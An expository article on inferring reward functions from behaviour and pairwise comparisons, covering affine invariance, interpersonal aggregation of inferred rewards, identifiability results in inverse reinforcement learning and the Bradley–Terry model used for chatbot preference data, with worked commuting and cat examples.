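# Adding up inferred rewards: what behaviour and comparisons reveal, and how rewards are calibrated across people and agents

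## Inferred rewards and the sum across people

Reward inference is the attempt to work out what a person, an animal or a machine wants from what it does or which options it prefers. The result is a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step or outcome. Machine-learning researchers use inferred reward functions to train robots and chatbots on tasks whose goal nobody can write down directly, and economists estimate similar functions to predict how people will respond to a new tax. Behaviour and comparisons leave open the function's scale (whether a good outcome scores 1 or 100) and its offset (where zero lies). A designer serving one person can usually ignore both, because the same course of action comes out best either way. But when the designer adds up several people's rewards, the scales determine whose wishes prevail.

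### A reward function at work

Ana drives to work each morning. The standard model of her situation is a Markov decision process, which consists of states (where Ana is and what traffic surrounds her), actions (the turns she can take), transition probabilities (how likely each next state is), a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy gives the action Ana takes in each state, or the probability of each action if she doesn't always choose the same one.

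Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the reward depend on the state s, the action a and the state s′ that follows. They define the return of a path through the process as its total discounted reward:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Later rewards count for less. Since traffic is uncertain, the model ranks Ana's policies by expected return, the average return over possible paths, weighted by their probabilities.

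Suppose, for example, that γ is 0.9, every route has two stretches, and Ana receives a reward of 0 per step once she is at work.

- The river road costs her 2 on each stretch, so its return is −2 + 0.9 × (−2) = −3.8.
- The ring road costs 1.4 and then 2.3, which comes to −3.47.
- The motorway costs 1 on the first stretch. On the second it costs 1 with probability 0.7 and 6, in a jam, with probability 0.3. The second stretch therefore averages −2.5, and the expected return is −1 + 0.9 × (−2.5) = −3.25.

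Ana's best policy is to take the motorway. If the chance of a jam rose to one half, the motorway's expected return would drop to −4.15 and the ring road would be best.

Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the returns to −325, −347 and −380, and the motorway still has the highest return. Adding 1 to the reward of every step for ever raises every return by 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, which also leaves the order unchanged. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) likens the multiplication to a switch between dollars and cents, and the addition to background income that the agent receives whatever it does. On this view, a reward function that gives four states the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 is the same as one that gives them 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

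### What choices between lotteries fix

Economists met this freedom long before machine learning did. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. The theorem rests on four axioms:

- Completeness: the person can rank any two lotteries, ties included.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers L to M and M to N also prefers L to N.
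- Continuity: if M lies between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into L and M, in the same proportion, does not alter which of the two the person prefers.

Anyone who satisfies all four behaves as if maximising the expected value of some numerical function of outcomes. Economists call this a utility function, and it has the same role as the return does for Ana. The second half of the theorem is that if u is such a function, then so is au + b for any positive scale a and any offset b, and no other function is. Replacing u by au + b is called a positive affine transformation.

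The proof includes a method for finding the numbers. We assign the value 1 to Ana's best outcome, the motorway, and 0 to her worst, the river road. We then offer her a choice between the ring road for certain and a lottery that yields the motorway with probability p and the river road otherwise, and adjust p until she is indifferent. With the returns above, she is indifferent at p = 0.6, so the ring road has the value 0.6. (Adding 3.8 to each of her returns and dividing by 0.55 gives the same three numbers.) The choice of 1 and 0 is arbitrary, but once they are fixed, Ana's preferences determine the 0.6. Lotteries are essential here because choices between certain outcomes would reveal only how Ana ranks the routes, and any value between 0 and 1 for the ring road would be consistent with that ranking.

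Temperature scales have the same structure. Fahrenheit is a positive affine transformation of Celsius, with a scale of 1.8 and an offset of 32. It makes no sense to call 20 °C twice as hot as 10 °C, because the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. Ratios of differences, however, are the same on both scales, so the step from 0 to 20 °C is twice the step from 20 to 30 °C on either one. Likewise, the step from the river road up to the ring road is one and a half times the step from the ring road to the motorway, whatever units we use for Ana's rewards. The analogy fails when we compare two people. We can put two thermometers with different markings in the same ice water and the same boiling water, then use the readings to convert between them. We have no equally uncontroversial reference points for converting between Ana's scale and someone else's.

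Real people also fit the axioms only loosely. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training language models from human feedback, Lambert says that practitioners rely on the theorem when they fit a single numerical reward, but that its conditions mostly fail. He argues that preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, and can be circular on complex questions. These objections raise serious doubts about whether a stable reward function exists at all. Adding rewards across people is a separate problem, which remains even if every person satisfies the axioms perfectly.

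### From data to a sum

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the commuting model. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. In the inverse problem, as Skalse and Abate describe it, an algorithm starts from a policy that someone has computed from an unknown reward function and must recover a function as close as possible to the original. This requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how behaviour follows from reward, such as perfect optimality or optimality with some noise. Even then, several reward functions usually fit. This matters little for a system that only has to imitate a driver, since any function that reproduces the driving will do, but a study of what the driver wants needs a function close to the true one.

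The method's largest published application is also in route choice, as far as Rawat and Rust know (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A Google Maps project used 110 million trips to estimate a route-preference function with 360 million parameters, covering trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

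The Bradley–Terry model describes how people choose between two options, such as two answers from a chatbot. The chance of picking each option depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing. Equal rewards give an even split, and a wider gap makes the option with the higher reward more likely to be picked. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, describes how developers of language models fit a reward model to many such choices and then train the chatbot to score well on it.

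Many systems built on these methods serve more than one person, and people disagree. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) study a robot that watches one demonstration from each of several people, infers a reward function for each person, and acts on an aggregate of those functions. They mostly use the sum, the utilitarian criterion, but also mention the egalitarian criterion, which maximises the reward of whoever is worst off. The sum is appealing because it takes everyone into account and lets a large gain to one person outweigh a small loss to another, which a majority vote does not.

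A 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives a more formal reason. Suppose each person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and so do society's. Suppose also that society's preferences treat people symmetrically and are indifferent between two prospects whenever all the individuals are. Then, as *The Sign Estimator* (2025) summarises the result, society must rank prospects by the sum of individual utilities, up to a positive affine transformation. That paper, which concerns language models trained on people with differing tastes, notes that the theorem is about lotteries, whereas the users in its own setting compare definite outcomes. A deeper difficulty is that treating people symmetrically has a clear meaning only when their utilities are already in the same units.

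### Ana and Ben share a car

Suppose Ana now travels with Ben in a self-driving car that has to pick one route for both. Call the motorway A, the ring road B and the river road C. Ana values them at 1, 0.6 and 0. Ben likes the river and hates the motorway, and he values the three routes at 0, 0.6 and 1. Like Ana, he would accept the ring road in exchange for a 60% chance of his favourite and a 40% chance of his least favourite.

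Ben's numbers are unique only up to a positive affine transformation, so the car's designer may multiply all of them by any positive number k. This changes the totals across people but not the choices Ben would make between routes or between lotteries over routes.

| Route | Ana | Ben | Total, k = 0.5 | Total, k = 1 | Total, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (motorway) | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 1 |
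| B (ring road) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | **1.2** | 1.8 |
| C (river road) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | **2** |

For any k, the totals are 1 for A, 0.6 + 0.6k for B and k for C. Route A has the highest total when k is below 2/3, B when k is between 2/3 and 1.5, and C when k is above 1.5. Ben's behaviour is compatible with every value of k, so it can't show which route is best for the pair.

Setting k = 1 makes both people's numbers run from 0 to 1, but the designer chose that convention and did not infer it from the data. Suppose the designer had instead kept Ana's original returns of −3.25, −3.47 and −3.8, which describe her preferences exactly as well, and added Ben's 0, 0.6 and 1. The totals would be −3.25, −2.87 and −2.8, and the car would take the river road even though nothing about either passenger had changed.

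The offset, by contrast, does not affect which route has the highest sum, because adding 5 to all of Ben's numbers adds 5 to every total. But it does matter if the designer uses the egalitarian criterion instead. With the numbers in the table, the worse-off passenger gets 0 on the motorway, 0 on the river road and something positive on the ring road, so the ring road (B) wins for every k. Adding 2 to Ben's values would not change any of his choices, but it would make Ana the worse-off passenger on every route, so the egalitarian choice would become her favourite, the motorway.

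People also have a reason to misrepresent the scale of their rewards. Fickinger and colleagues show that a person who knows how the robot learns can gain by acting as if he likes or dislikes something more than he does, and that for a common family of algorithms he can quickly compute his best exaggeration. In the shared car, Ben gets the river road if he can convince the designer that his k is 2.

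### Reward, comparison and weight

The dispute over the route involves three questions that need different kinds of answer: what each person's own reward is, how different people's rewards compare, and what weight each person should get.

The designer learns Ben's own reward from evidence about Ben. More trips or more comparisons can show whether the ring road is worth 0.6 or 0.7 to him, and a better behavioural model can correct for his mistakes. With unlimited evidence of this sort, the designer would know his preferences over every lottery but still not know k. Some conclusions about groups require only each person's own preferences. Rawat and Rust describe a study of the Danish car market in which economists estimated consumers' preferences and found that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher tax on petrol, could leave most citizens better off. Counting the winners only requires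 comparing each household with itself before and after the reform, but claiming that the winners gain more than the losers lose requires comparing households with each other.

An interpersonal comparison states that a gain to one person is larger than, smaller than or equal to a gain to another. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) separates making these comparisons from learning what each person prefers, because a developer with perfect access to every labeller's preferences would still need some measure of their intensity before averaging them. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) defines a set of utility functions as comparable when one can read them all as expressed in a common unit.

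The same paper gives an example that counts against using money as that unit. Adding up each household's utility, measured in money at prices common to all households, favours a different policy from the one favoured by a sum of comparable utilities. The paper also shows that each of the most widely studied ways of combining expected-utility preferences amounts to adding up some comparable set of utilities. Requiring a common unit therefore rules out incoherent sums, but it does not determine which of these methods to use, so someone still has to choose the unit.

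How much weight each person should get is an ethical or political question, and it would remain even if a perfect instrument could measure everyone's gains in one unit. Perhaps Ben should count for more because he is ill, or for less because Ana owns the car. Weight and unit are indistinguishable in the arithmetic. If the designer gives Ana the weight v and Ben the weight w, the car maximises v × (Ana's reward) + w × k × (Ben's reward), and only the ratio wk/v affects the route. A ratio of 2 may mean that the route matters twice as much to Ben and both passengers count equally, or that it matters equally to both and Ben counts double. So a designer who sets v and w to 1 to treat Ana and Ben equally has not yet done so in any definite sense, because k has not been fixed.

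Weights can also enter without anyone choosing them. Rawat points out that when a developer fits a reward model to the pooled labels of an unrepresentative group of contractors, the resulting policy follows an implicit rule for combining their preferences. That rule depends on who supplied the labels and on the statistical model the developer fitted.

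## What demonstrations reveal about a reward

A demonstration records what someone did in each state they passed through, such as the turns Ana took on her way to work. If the record is long enough, counting shows how often she takes each action in each state. Inferring a reward function from those frequencies is harder. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, group together all the reward functions that would produce the same data, since no further data of that kind can tell them apart. These groups are largest when the demonstrator never makes a mistake.

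### A demonstrator who always acts optimally

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour back to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal control of a system reveals the coefficients of the cost function behind it. They credit Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, with observing that the reward function is not uniquely determined, even if the observer knows the optimal behaviour perfectly. The simplest reason is that a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal. If every road gives Ana a reward of 0, all routes are equally good, so taking the motorway is optimal. A reward of 1 for whatever Ana does in each state, and 0 for anything else, also explains her behaviour.

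Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and let R be the list of rewards, one for each state. Let P\* be the matrix of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's choices, and Pₐ the matrix for some other action a. The value of a state is the expected return from it onwards, so the list of values V satisfies V = R + γP\*V, which gives V = (I − γP\*)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The reward of the current state is the same whatever the agent does there. The demonstrator's choice is therefore optimal exactly when it leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as any other action would, a step that Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives from the definition of an optimal policy. In symbols, P\*V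 ≥ PₐV, and substituting for V gives

(P\* − Pₐ)(I − γP\*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The reward function R = 0 satisfies this condition. If two reward functions satisfy it, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either one. The set of solutions is therefore much wider than the positive affine transformations of a single function. Ana's choices between lotteries fixed the ring road's value at 0.6, on a scale where the motorway is 1 and the river road is 0. By itself, her choice of the motorway fits values of 0.6, 0.1 and −3 equally well, though −3 would make the ring road the worst of the three.

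Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing, among the solutions, the reward that most clearly separates the demonstrator's policy from the alternatives. Later algorithms use other rules, such as matching how often certain features appear in the demonstrations. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) list many such rules in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and point out that none guarantees finding the true reward.

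A slightly stronger assumption does rule out the constant reward. Skalse and colleagues consider a demonstrator who uses every optimal action at least some of the time, so that an action she never takes must be worse. They show exactly what freedom is left. We may give each state any value Ψ(s) we like, as long as the rewards satisfy two conditions:

- For an action the demonstrator takes, the expected value of R(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) equals Ψ(s).
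- For an action she never takes, it is less than Ψ(s), by any amount.

The observer therefore learns that the rejected actions are worse but not how much worse. If the record consists of Ana's actual journeys, it also contains nothing about how she would behave on roads she never visits. The rewards on those roads can take almost any value, provided that turning onto one does not become attractive.

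### Potential shaping

One kind of freedom is present whether or not the demonstrator makes mistakes. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward of every step from s to s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This change is called potential shaping, and Φ is the potential. As Cao and colleagues recount, Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it preserves the optimal policies of every Markov decision process. To see why, add up the extra terms along a path, discounting each step as usual:

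[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and so does every later term. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, because discounting shrinks the last term towards zero as the path gets longer. All paths from the same starting state therefore gain or lose the same amount, and so do all policies. The argument does not use the transition probabilities, so the result holds in every environment.

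Ana's reward is −1.4 on the first stretch of the ring road and −2.3 on the second, so with a discount factor of 0.9 her return is −3.47. Suppose we give the point between the two stretches a potential of 10 and every other state a potential of 0. The reward for the first stretch becomes −1.4 + 0.9 × 10 = 7.6, and the reward for the second becomes −2.3 − 10 = −12.3. The return is still 7.6 + 0.9 × (−12.3) = −3.47, but anyone reading the new rewards would conclude that Ana likes the first stretch and strongly dislikes the second.

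The offset is a special case in which every state has the same potential. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of −10, each step gains 10 and loses 9, so every reward rises by 1. This is harmless only if the agent cannot affect how many steps earn the bonus. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, notes that a constant shift is safe when the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. If Ana's rewards stopped when she arrived at work, a bonus for each stretch would favour routes with more stretches. Skalse and colleagues avoid this by requiring the potential to be 0 in any state where the process ends.

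### A noisy demonstrator

A demonstrator who makes mistakes reveals more about the reward than one who always acts optimally, provided that mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. Cao and colleagues use a standard model in which the agent maximises its expected discounted reward plus a bonus at each step for spreading its choices. The bonus is λ times the entropy of the choice probabilities, which is 0 when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. λ is the amount of noise and equals 1/β, where β is the choice precision.

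Write f(s, a) for the reward of an action and V(s) for the value of a state, including future bonuses. The total value of an action is Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], where E means the average over possible next states. The best policy under this objective is

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ), with V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a) / λ).

If an agent takes one action four times as often as another in the same state, the difference between their values of Q is λ log 4. The frequencies thus reveal how much better one action is than another, which a perfectly optimal demonstrator never shows. They do not separate the immediate reward from the value of what comes later. Taking logarithms of the policy and rearranging gives the first theorem of Cao and colleagues, which holds for any function v that assigns a number to each state:

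f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γE[v(s′)] + v(s).

For every choice of v, this reward produces the observed policy, and v is its value function. The terms in v are potential shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over next states. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find, but the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers. The remaining n unknowns correspond to the values of v, one for each state.

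Biologists also use inverse reinforcement learning to study animals. For example, a cat might have two rooms and each minute either stay in one or switch to the other. It stays 80% of the time in room 1 and 50% of the time in room 2. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the three reward functions in the table all fit this behaviour perfectly.

| Room and action | Frequency | λ = 1, v = (0, 0) | λ = 1, v = (10, 0) | λ = 2, v = (20, 0) |
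|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1, stay | 80% | −0.22 | 0.78 | 1.55 |
| Room 1, switch | 20% | −1.61 | 8.39 | 16.78 |
| Room 2, stay | 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −1.39 |
| Room 2, switch | 50% | −0.69 | −9.69 | −19.39 |

With v = (0, 0), the rewards are the logarithms of the frequencies, and staying in room 1 is more rewarding than leaving it. With v = (10, 0), leaving room 1 has a much higher immediate reward (8.39) than staying (0.78). The cat still usually stays, because being in room 1 next minute is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. That brings the total for staying to 9.78, which is 1.39 more than the total for leaving, the same margin as before. The cat's behaviour therefore does not show even which action has the higher immediate reward. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) describes the same limit in robotics, where demonstrations show how the actions within a state rank but not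 how good the state itself is.

Algorithms often fix v implicitly, which hides this freedom. Cao and colleagues argue that the popular maximum-entropy methods in effect take v to be constant, which treats the demonstrator as caring only about the present. For the cat, such a method would return the column for v = (0, 0), up to a constant. Economists usually state the choice as a normalisation, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses one to pick out one of the rewards that fit. Normalising is convenient for estimation but adds no information about the cat.

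Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. This assumption leaves only a constant undetermined when no potential other than a constant one changes the rewards of all actions in a state equally. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives this condition and credits the general result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to Cao and colleagues. The two rooms meet the condition, but the assumption is false for this cat. If only the rooms mattered, the cat would stay in room 1 because it preferred to be there, and it would leave room 2 as often as it stays in room 1, 80% of the time. It leaves room 2 only half the time, so no reward that depends on the room alone can explain its behaviour.

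The last column of the table shows that doubling λ and v doubles every reward but leaves the cat's behaviour the same, because the policy depends only on rewards divided by λ. An observer who doesn't know how noisy the cat is cannot distinguish strong preferences with a lot of noise from weak preferences with little noise. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* makes the same point about travellers. Theorems that seem to recover the scale from noisy behaviour, including those of Cao and colleagues and of Skalse and colleagues, assume that λ or β is known. The scale doesn't matter for the cat alone, but it does once someone adds the cat's rewards to another agent's.

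### Rewards that depend on what happens next

So far the noisy demonstrator's reward has depended only on the state and the action. Skalse and colleagues also let it depend on the next state, as Ana's does when a jam makes the motorway worse. This adds a freedom they call S′-redistribution, in which the rewards for possible next states can change as long as their expected value for each state and action stays the same. On Ana's second stretch of motorway, where the chance of a jam is 0.3, her rewards of −1 on a clear road and −6 in a jam average −2.5. Rewards of −4 on a clear road and +1 in a jam have the same average, so they predict the same driving, even though they imply that she prefers a jam to a clear road.

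Since agents in these models choose by expected value, this freedom affects every kind of demonstration. Skalse and colleagues prove that it remains even if the observer knows the whole table of action values Q. A noisy policy with a known β determines the reward except for S′-redistribution and potential shaping. They prove this for the entropy model above and for the Boltzmann-rational model, in which choices follow the same exponential rule but the agent evaluates each action as if it would act perfectly from then on. If the observer sees trajectories instead of the policy, the rewards of steps that the agent can never reach are also undetermined. None of these changes to the reward affects which policies are optimal in the environment where the demonstrations took place.

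They can matter a lot in a different environment. Suppose roadworks raise the chance of a jam to one half. Ana's best route is then the ring road, with a return of −3.47. With the reward of −4 and +1, the second stretch of motorway averages −1.5 and the motorway's return is −2.35, so a car using this function would still take the motorway. We can make the error as large as we like. Rewards of −156.25 on a clear road and 356.25 in a jam also average −2.5 under the old probabilities, but they average 100 under the new ones.

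Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. For states and actions whose transition probabilities differ between two environments, we can choose any expected rewards in the new environment, and some reward function will produce them while fitting the old environment perfectly. Demonstrations from the old environment therefore guarantee nothing about those states and actions in the new one. Skalse and colleagues note that this result depends on allowing the reward to vary with the next state. An observer with good reason to think that only actions matter would be right to rule out such variation, which removes S′-redistribution.

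But a milder problem remains, because the formula for f(s, a) includes an average over next states in the old environment. Suppose the cat's door starts to stick, so that half of the cat's attempts to switch rooms fail. Before this change, the rewards for v = (0, 0) and v = (10, 0) predicted the same behaviour. Now, with λ = 1, the rewards for v = (0, 0) predict that the cat will still choose to stay 80% of the time in room 1 and 50% in room 2, while those for v = (10, 0) predict 57% and 75%. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people adapt their behaviour when a policy changes, so past behaviour does not predict the effects of a reform unless we know the specific rewards behind it.

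### One reward in several environments

Since changing the environment can separate rewards that used to look the same, an observer can learn from such changes. Suppose we observe two noisy agents with the same reward function and the same λ but different discount factors, γ and γ̃, or different transition probabilities. If their policies are π and π̃, with value functions v and ṽ, the theorem of Cao and colleagues gives two expressions for the same reward. Setting them equal gives one equation for each state and action:

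λ log(π(a | s) / π̃(a | s)) = γE[v(s′)] − v(s) − γ̃Ẽ[ṽ(s′)] + ṽ(s).

Here Ẽ is the average under the second agent's transition probabilities. The left-hand side is known, and the unknowns are two values for each state. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the values, and hence the reward, except for a constant. Behaviour can never determine this constant, because adding it to every reward changes no one's behaviour.

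Now consider a second cat with the same rooms and the same reward function, but less patience: its discount factor is 0.5. If the rewards for v = (0, 0) are correct, it will stay in room 1 80% of the time, like the first cat. If the rewards for v = (10, 0) are correct, it will stay there less than 5% of the time, because the large immediate reward for leaving now outweighs later rewards. The second cat's behaviour therefore shows which of these two sets of rewards is wrong, which the first cat's behaviour can't do, however long we watch it.

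Rolland and colleagues turned the requirement that the environments "differ enough" into a test of a matrix's rank, the number of independent equations it contains. With two agents and n states, the rank must be 2n − 1, one less than the number of unknowns. When only the discount factor differs, it is enough to subtract each action's transition matrix from that of a reference action, stack the differences and check that the result has rank n − 1. For the cats, the difference between staying and switching has rank 1, as required. The test is less reliable with real data, because transition probabilities are estimates and small errors can change the rank. Cao and colleagues also warn that if the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

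A deadline can have the same effect as a second environment. Suppose the cat's day ends after a fixed number of minutes, with a known reward at the end, and its reward function stays the same throughout. In the last minute the cat has no later choices to plan for, so its behaviour reveals which action has the higher immediate reward and by how much. Its behaviour a minute earlier shows how much better being in one room is than being in the other. Cao and colleagues prove that one noisy agent's changing policy can determine the reward up to a constant in this way, if the agent can reach every state and its actions vary enough in where they lead.

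The theorem requires the observer to know λ and to know that both agents share it. If λ is the same but unknown, the equations determine the reward only up to a positive affine transformation, because doubling λ and every reward together leaves the agents' behaviour unchanged. If the second cat is noisier than the first, an observer who assumes equal noise will misread some of that noise as a difference in values, or will find that no reward fits both cats. Perfectly optimal agents have no noise against which to measure rewards. Cao and colleagues point out that Amin and Singh's earlier work on such agents uses carefully chosen environments to recover rewards that depend only on the state, but leaves both the scale and the offset undetermined.

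The agents must also have the same reward function. An observer cannot combine a record of Ana's driving with one of Ben's, because they want different things. To use these results, the observer would have to see each of them in several environments, and each person's rewards would still be measured against that person's own noise.

Some parts of a reward cannot be inferred from behaviour, however many environments we use. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with a variable that changes independently of everything the agent does, such as the weather or the stock market. Ana may love sunny days, but a bonus for sunshine raises the value of all her actions equally, so it doesn't affect how she drives. They suggest assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as time and distance, which leaves fewer numbers to find. If no weighted sum of those features is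 constant, even the offset can be recovered, but only because the assumption rules out adding a constant to the reward.

Many purposes don't require knowing the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which demonstrations from two environments are enough to train an optimal agent for a third, even though several reward functions still fit. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that linearly independent transition matrices across environments are enough for this.

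### Continuous states and human demonstrators

Most of these theorems assume a finite list of states and actions, but a car's position and speed are continuous. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result on potential shaping to very general spaces, including continuous ones, for processes with a fixed number of steps. Two rewards give a noisy agent the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by potential shaping, apart from changes in places the agent reaches with probability zero. As in the finite case, this is because shaping shifts the value of a state and the values of all its actions by the same amount, so the choice probabilities stay the same.

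The paper also shows that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the demonstrations determine the weights, the squared error in the weights shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. In this measure of error, a mistake in a weight counts more if it has a larger effect on behaviour. If some combination of weights has no effect on behaviour, more demonstrations never reduce the uncertainty about it.

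A further difficulty is that human demonstrators may not follow the assumed model. In one well-known discrepancy, behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k, instead of γᵗ. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and the benefit one step later is worth 30. With k = 1, the plan looks worthwhile at the start, since −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home instead. Skalse and Abate prove that, for agents who discount in this way, demonstrations generally do not even determine which policy is optimal. The result for exponential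 discounting, that all the rewards fitting a noisy agent share the same optimal policies, therefore fails for the kind of discounting that seems to describe people best.

Learning the model of how people choose from data is not a simple remedy. Skalse and Abate (2024) discuss earlier work by Armstrong and Mindermann on learning both a person's reward and how they make decisions from the same behaviour. An algorithm that looks for the simplest combination of the two always has degenerate solutions available, which fit the behaviour without capturing what the person wants. Some assumption about how people choose therefore has to come from outside the demonstrations.

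## What pairwise comparisons reveal about a reward

Demonstrations are hard to collect when few people can perform the task well, but many more people can judge which of two attempts is better. Developers of chatbots therefore show a labeller two answers to the same prompt and record which one the labeller picks. The Bradley–Terry model links these choices to rewards. With the choice precision β written in, it is

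P(y preferred to y′) = σ(β[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]).

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are the two answers, and r(x, y) is the reward of answer y. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. For example, σ(0) is 50%, σ(1) is 73% and σ(2) is 88%.

### Only the product βr

To infer rewards from choices, we run the formula backwards. If P is the chance that y wins, then

log(P / (1 − P)) = β[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)].

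Suppose the prompt asks how to boil an egg, and labellers prefer answer B to answer C 73% of the time and answer A to answer C 88% of the time. The log-odds of these preferences are 1 and 2, so the gaps in reward are 1 and 2 if β = 1, or 0.5 and 1 if β = 2. Under both values of β, labellers should prefer A to B 73% of the time, so comparing A with B can test the Bradley–Terry model but can't determine β.

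To find everything the choices leave open, suppose that a precision β with rewards r and a precision β̃ with rewards r̃ give the same probabilities. Since σ is strictly increasing, β[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)] must equal β̃[r̃(x, y) − r̃(x, y′)]. Rearranging gives

β̃r̃(x, y) − βr(x, y) = β̃r̃(x, y′) − βr(x, y′).

The left side doesn't involve y′ and the right side doesn't involve y, so both must equal a number that depends only on the prompt. Dividing by β̃ gives

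r̃(x, y) = (β/β̃) r(x, y) + C(x).

The data therefore determine only the product βr, up to a separate constant for each prompt. The table adds a second prompt, about a tax form, and shows three reward functions that fit the same choices perfectly.

| Prompt and answer | Chance of beating the prompt's worst answer | β = 1 | β = 1, egg rewards shifted by −10 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egg, A | 88% | 2 | −8 | 1 |
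| Egg, B | 73% | 1 | −9 | 0.5 |
| Egg, C | – | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Tax, D | 73% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tax, E | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first column of rewards, the best egg answer scores higher than either tax answer. After the shift, both tax answers score higher than every egg answer.

The scale is the same for both prompts only because the model assumes the same β for both. If labellers are noisier about tax than about eggs, each prompt has its own unknown scale as well as its own unknown constant. Comparing answers to different prompts would leave just one unknown constant for all the prompts those comparisons connect. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) recommends such comparisons for another reason: the answers tend to differ more in quality, so labellers make fewer mistakes. But it is not obvious what a labeller means by preferring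 an egg recipe to tax advice.

### Why developers set β to 1

The usual training formula, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it, omits β, which is equivalent to setting β = 1. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, explain that a separate β is redundant because changing it has the same effect as rescaling the rewards. However, they note that a separate β is useful when the training objective contains other terms, because rescaling the rewards may disturb those terms.

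Setting β, the labeller's precision, to 1 means that rewards are measured in units of the labeller's noise. A fitted gap of 2 may therefore mean a strong preference or a careful labeller. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the rewards of a prompt's answers follow a normal distribution. The share of correct labels then depends only on β times the standard deviation of those rewards, so doubling the labellers' precision has the same effect as doubling the spread of the rewards. The share is about 67% when the product is 1 and 78% when it is 2.

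The noise can come from differences between annotators rather than careless labelling. In Sun and colleagues' derivation, each annotator judges consistently but adds a personal bias to each answer's value, and the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution. A win rate of 73% then means that 73% of annotators prefer the answer. If two answers are identical except for a spelling mistake, and everybody mildly prefers the correct one, the win rate is close to 100% and the fitted gap is large even though nobody cares much. Setting β to 1 for everyone therefore treats agreement among annotators as strength of preference, and using that setting to compare different people is an ethical assumption as well as a statistical one.

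### What noise adds

A labeller who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about rewards than one who never does, and the same is true of demonstrators. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. On average, the gamble is better than the safe action if the win is worth 11, but worse if it is worth 9. In both cases, a labeller who compares the outcomes without mistakes ranks the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss last, so the comparisons do not show whether to gamble.

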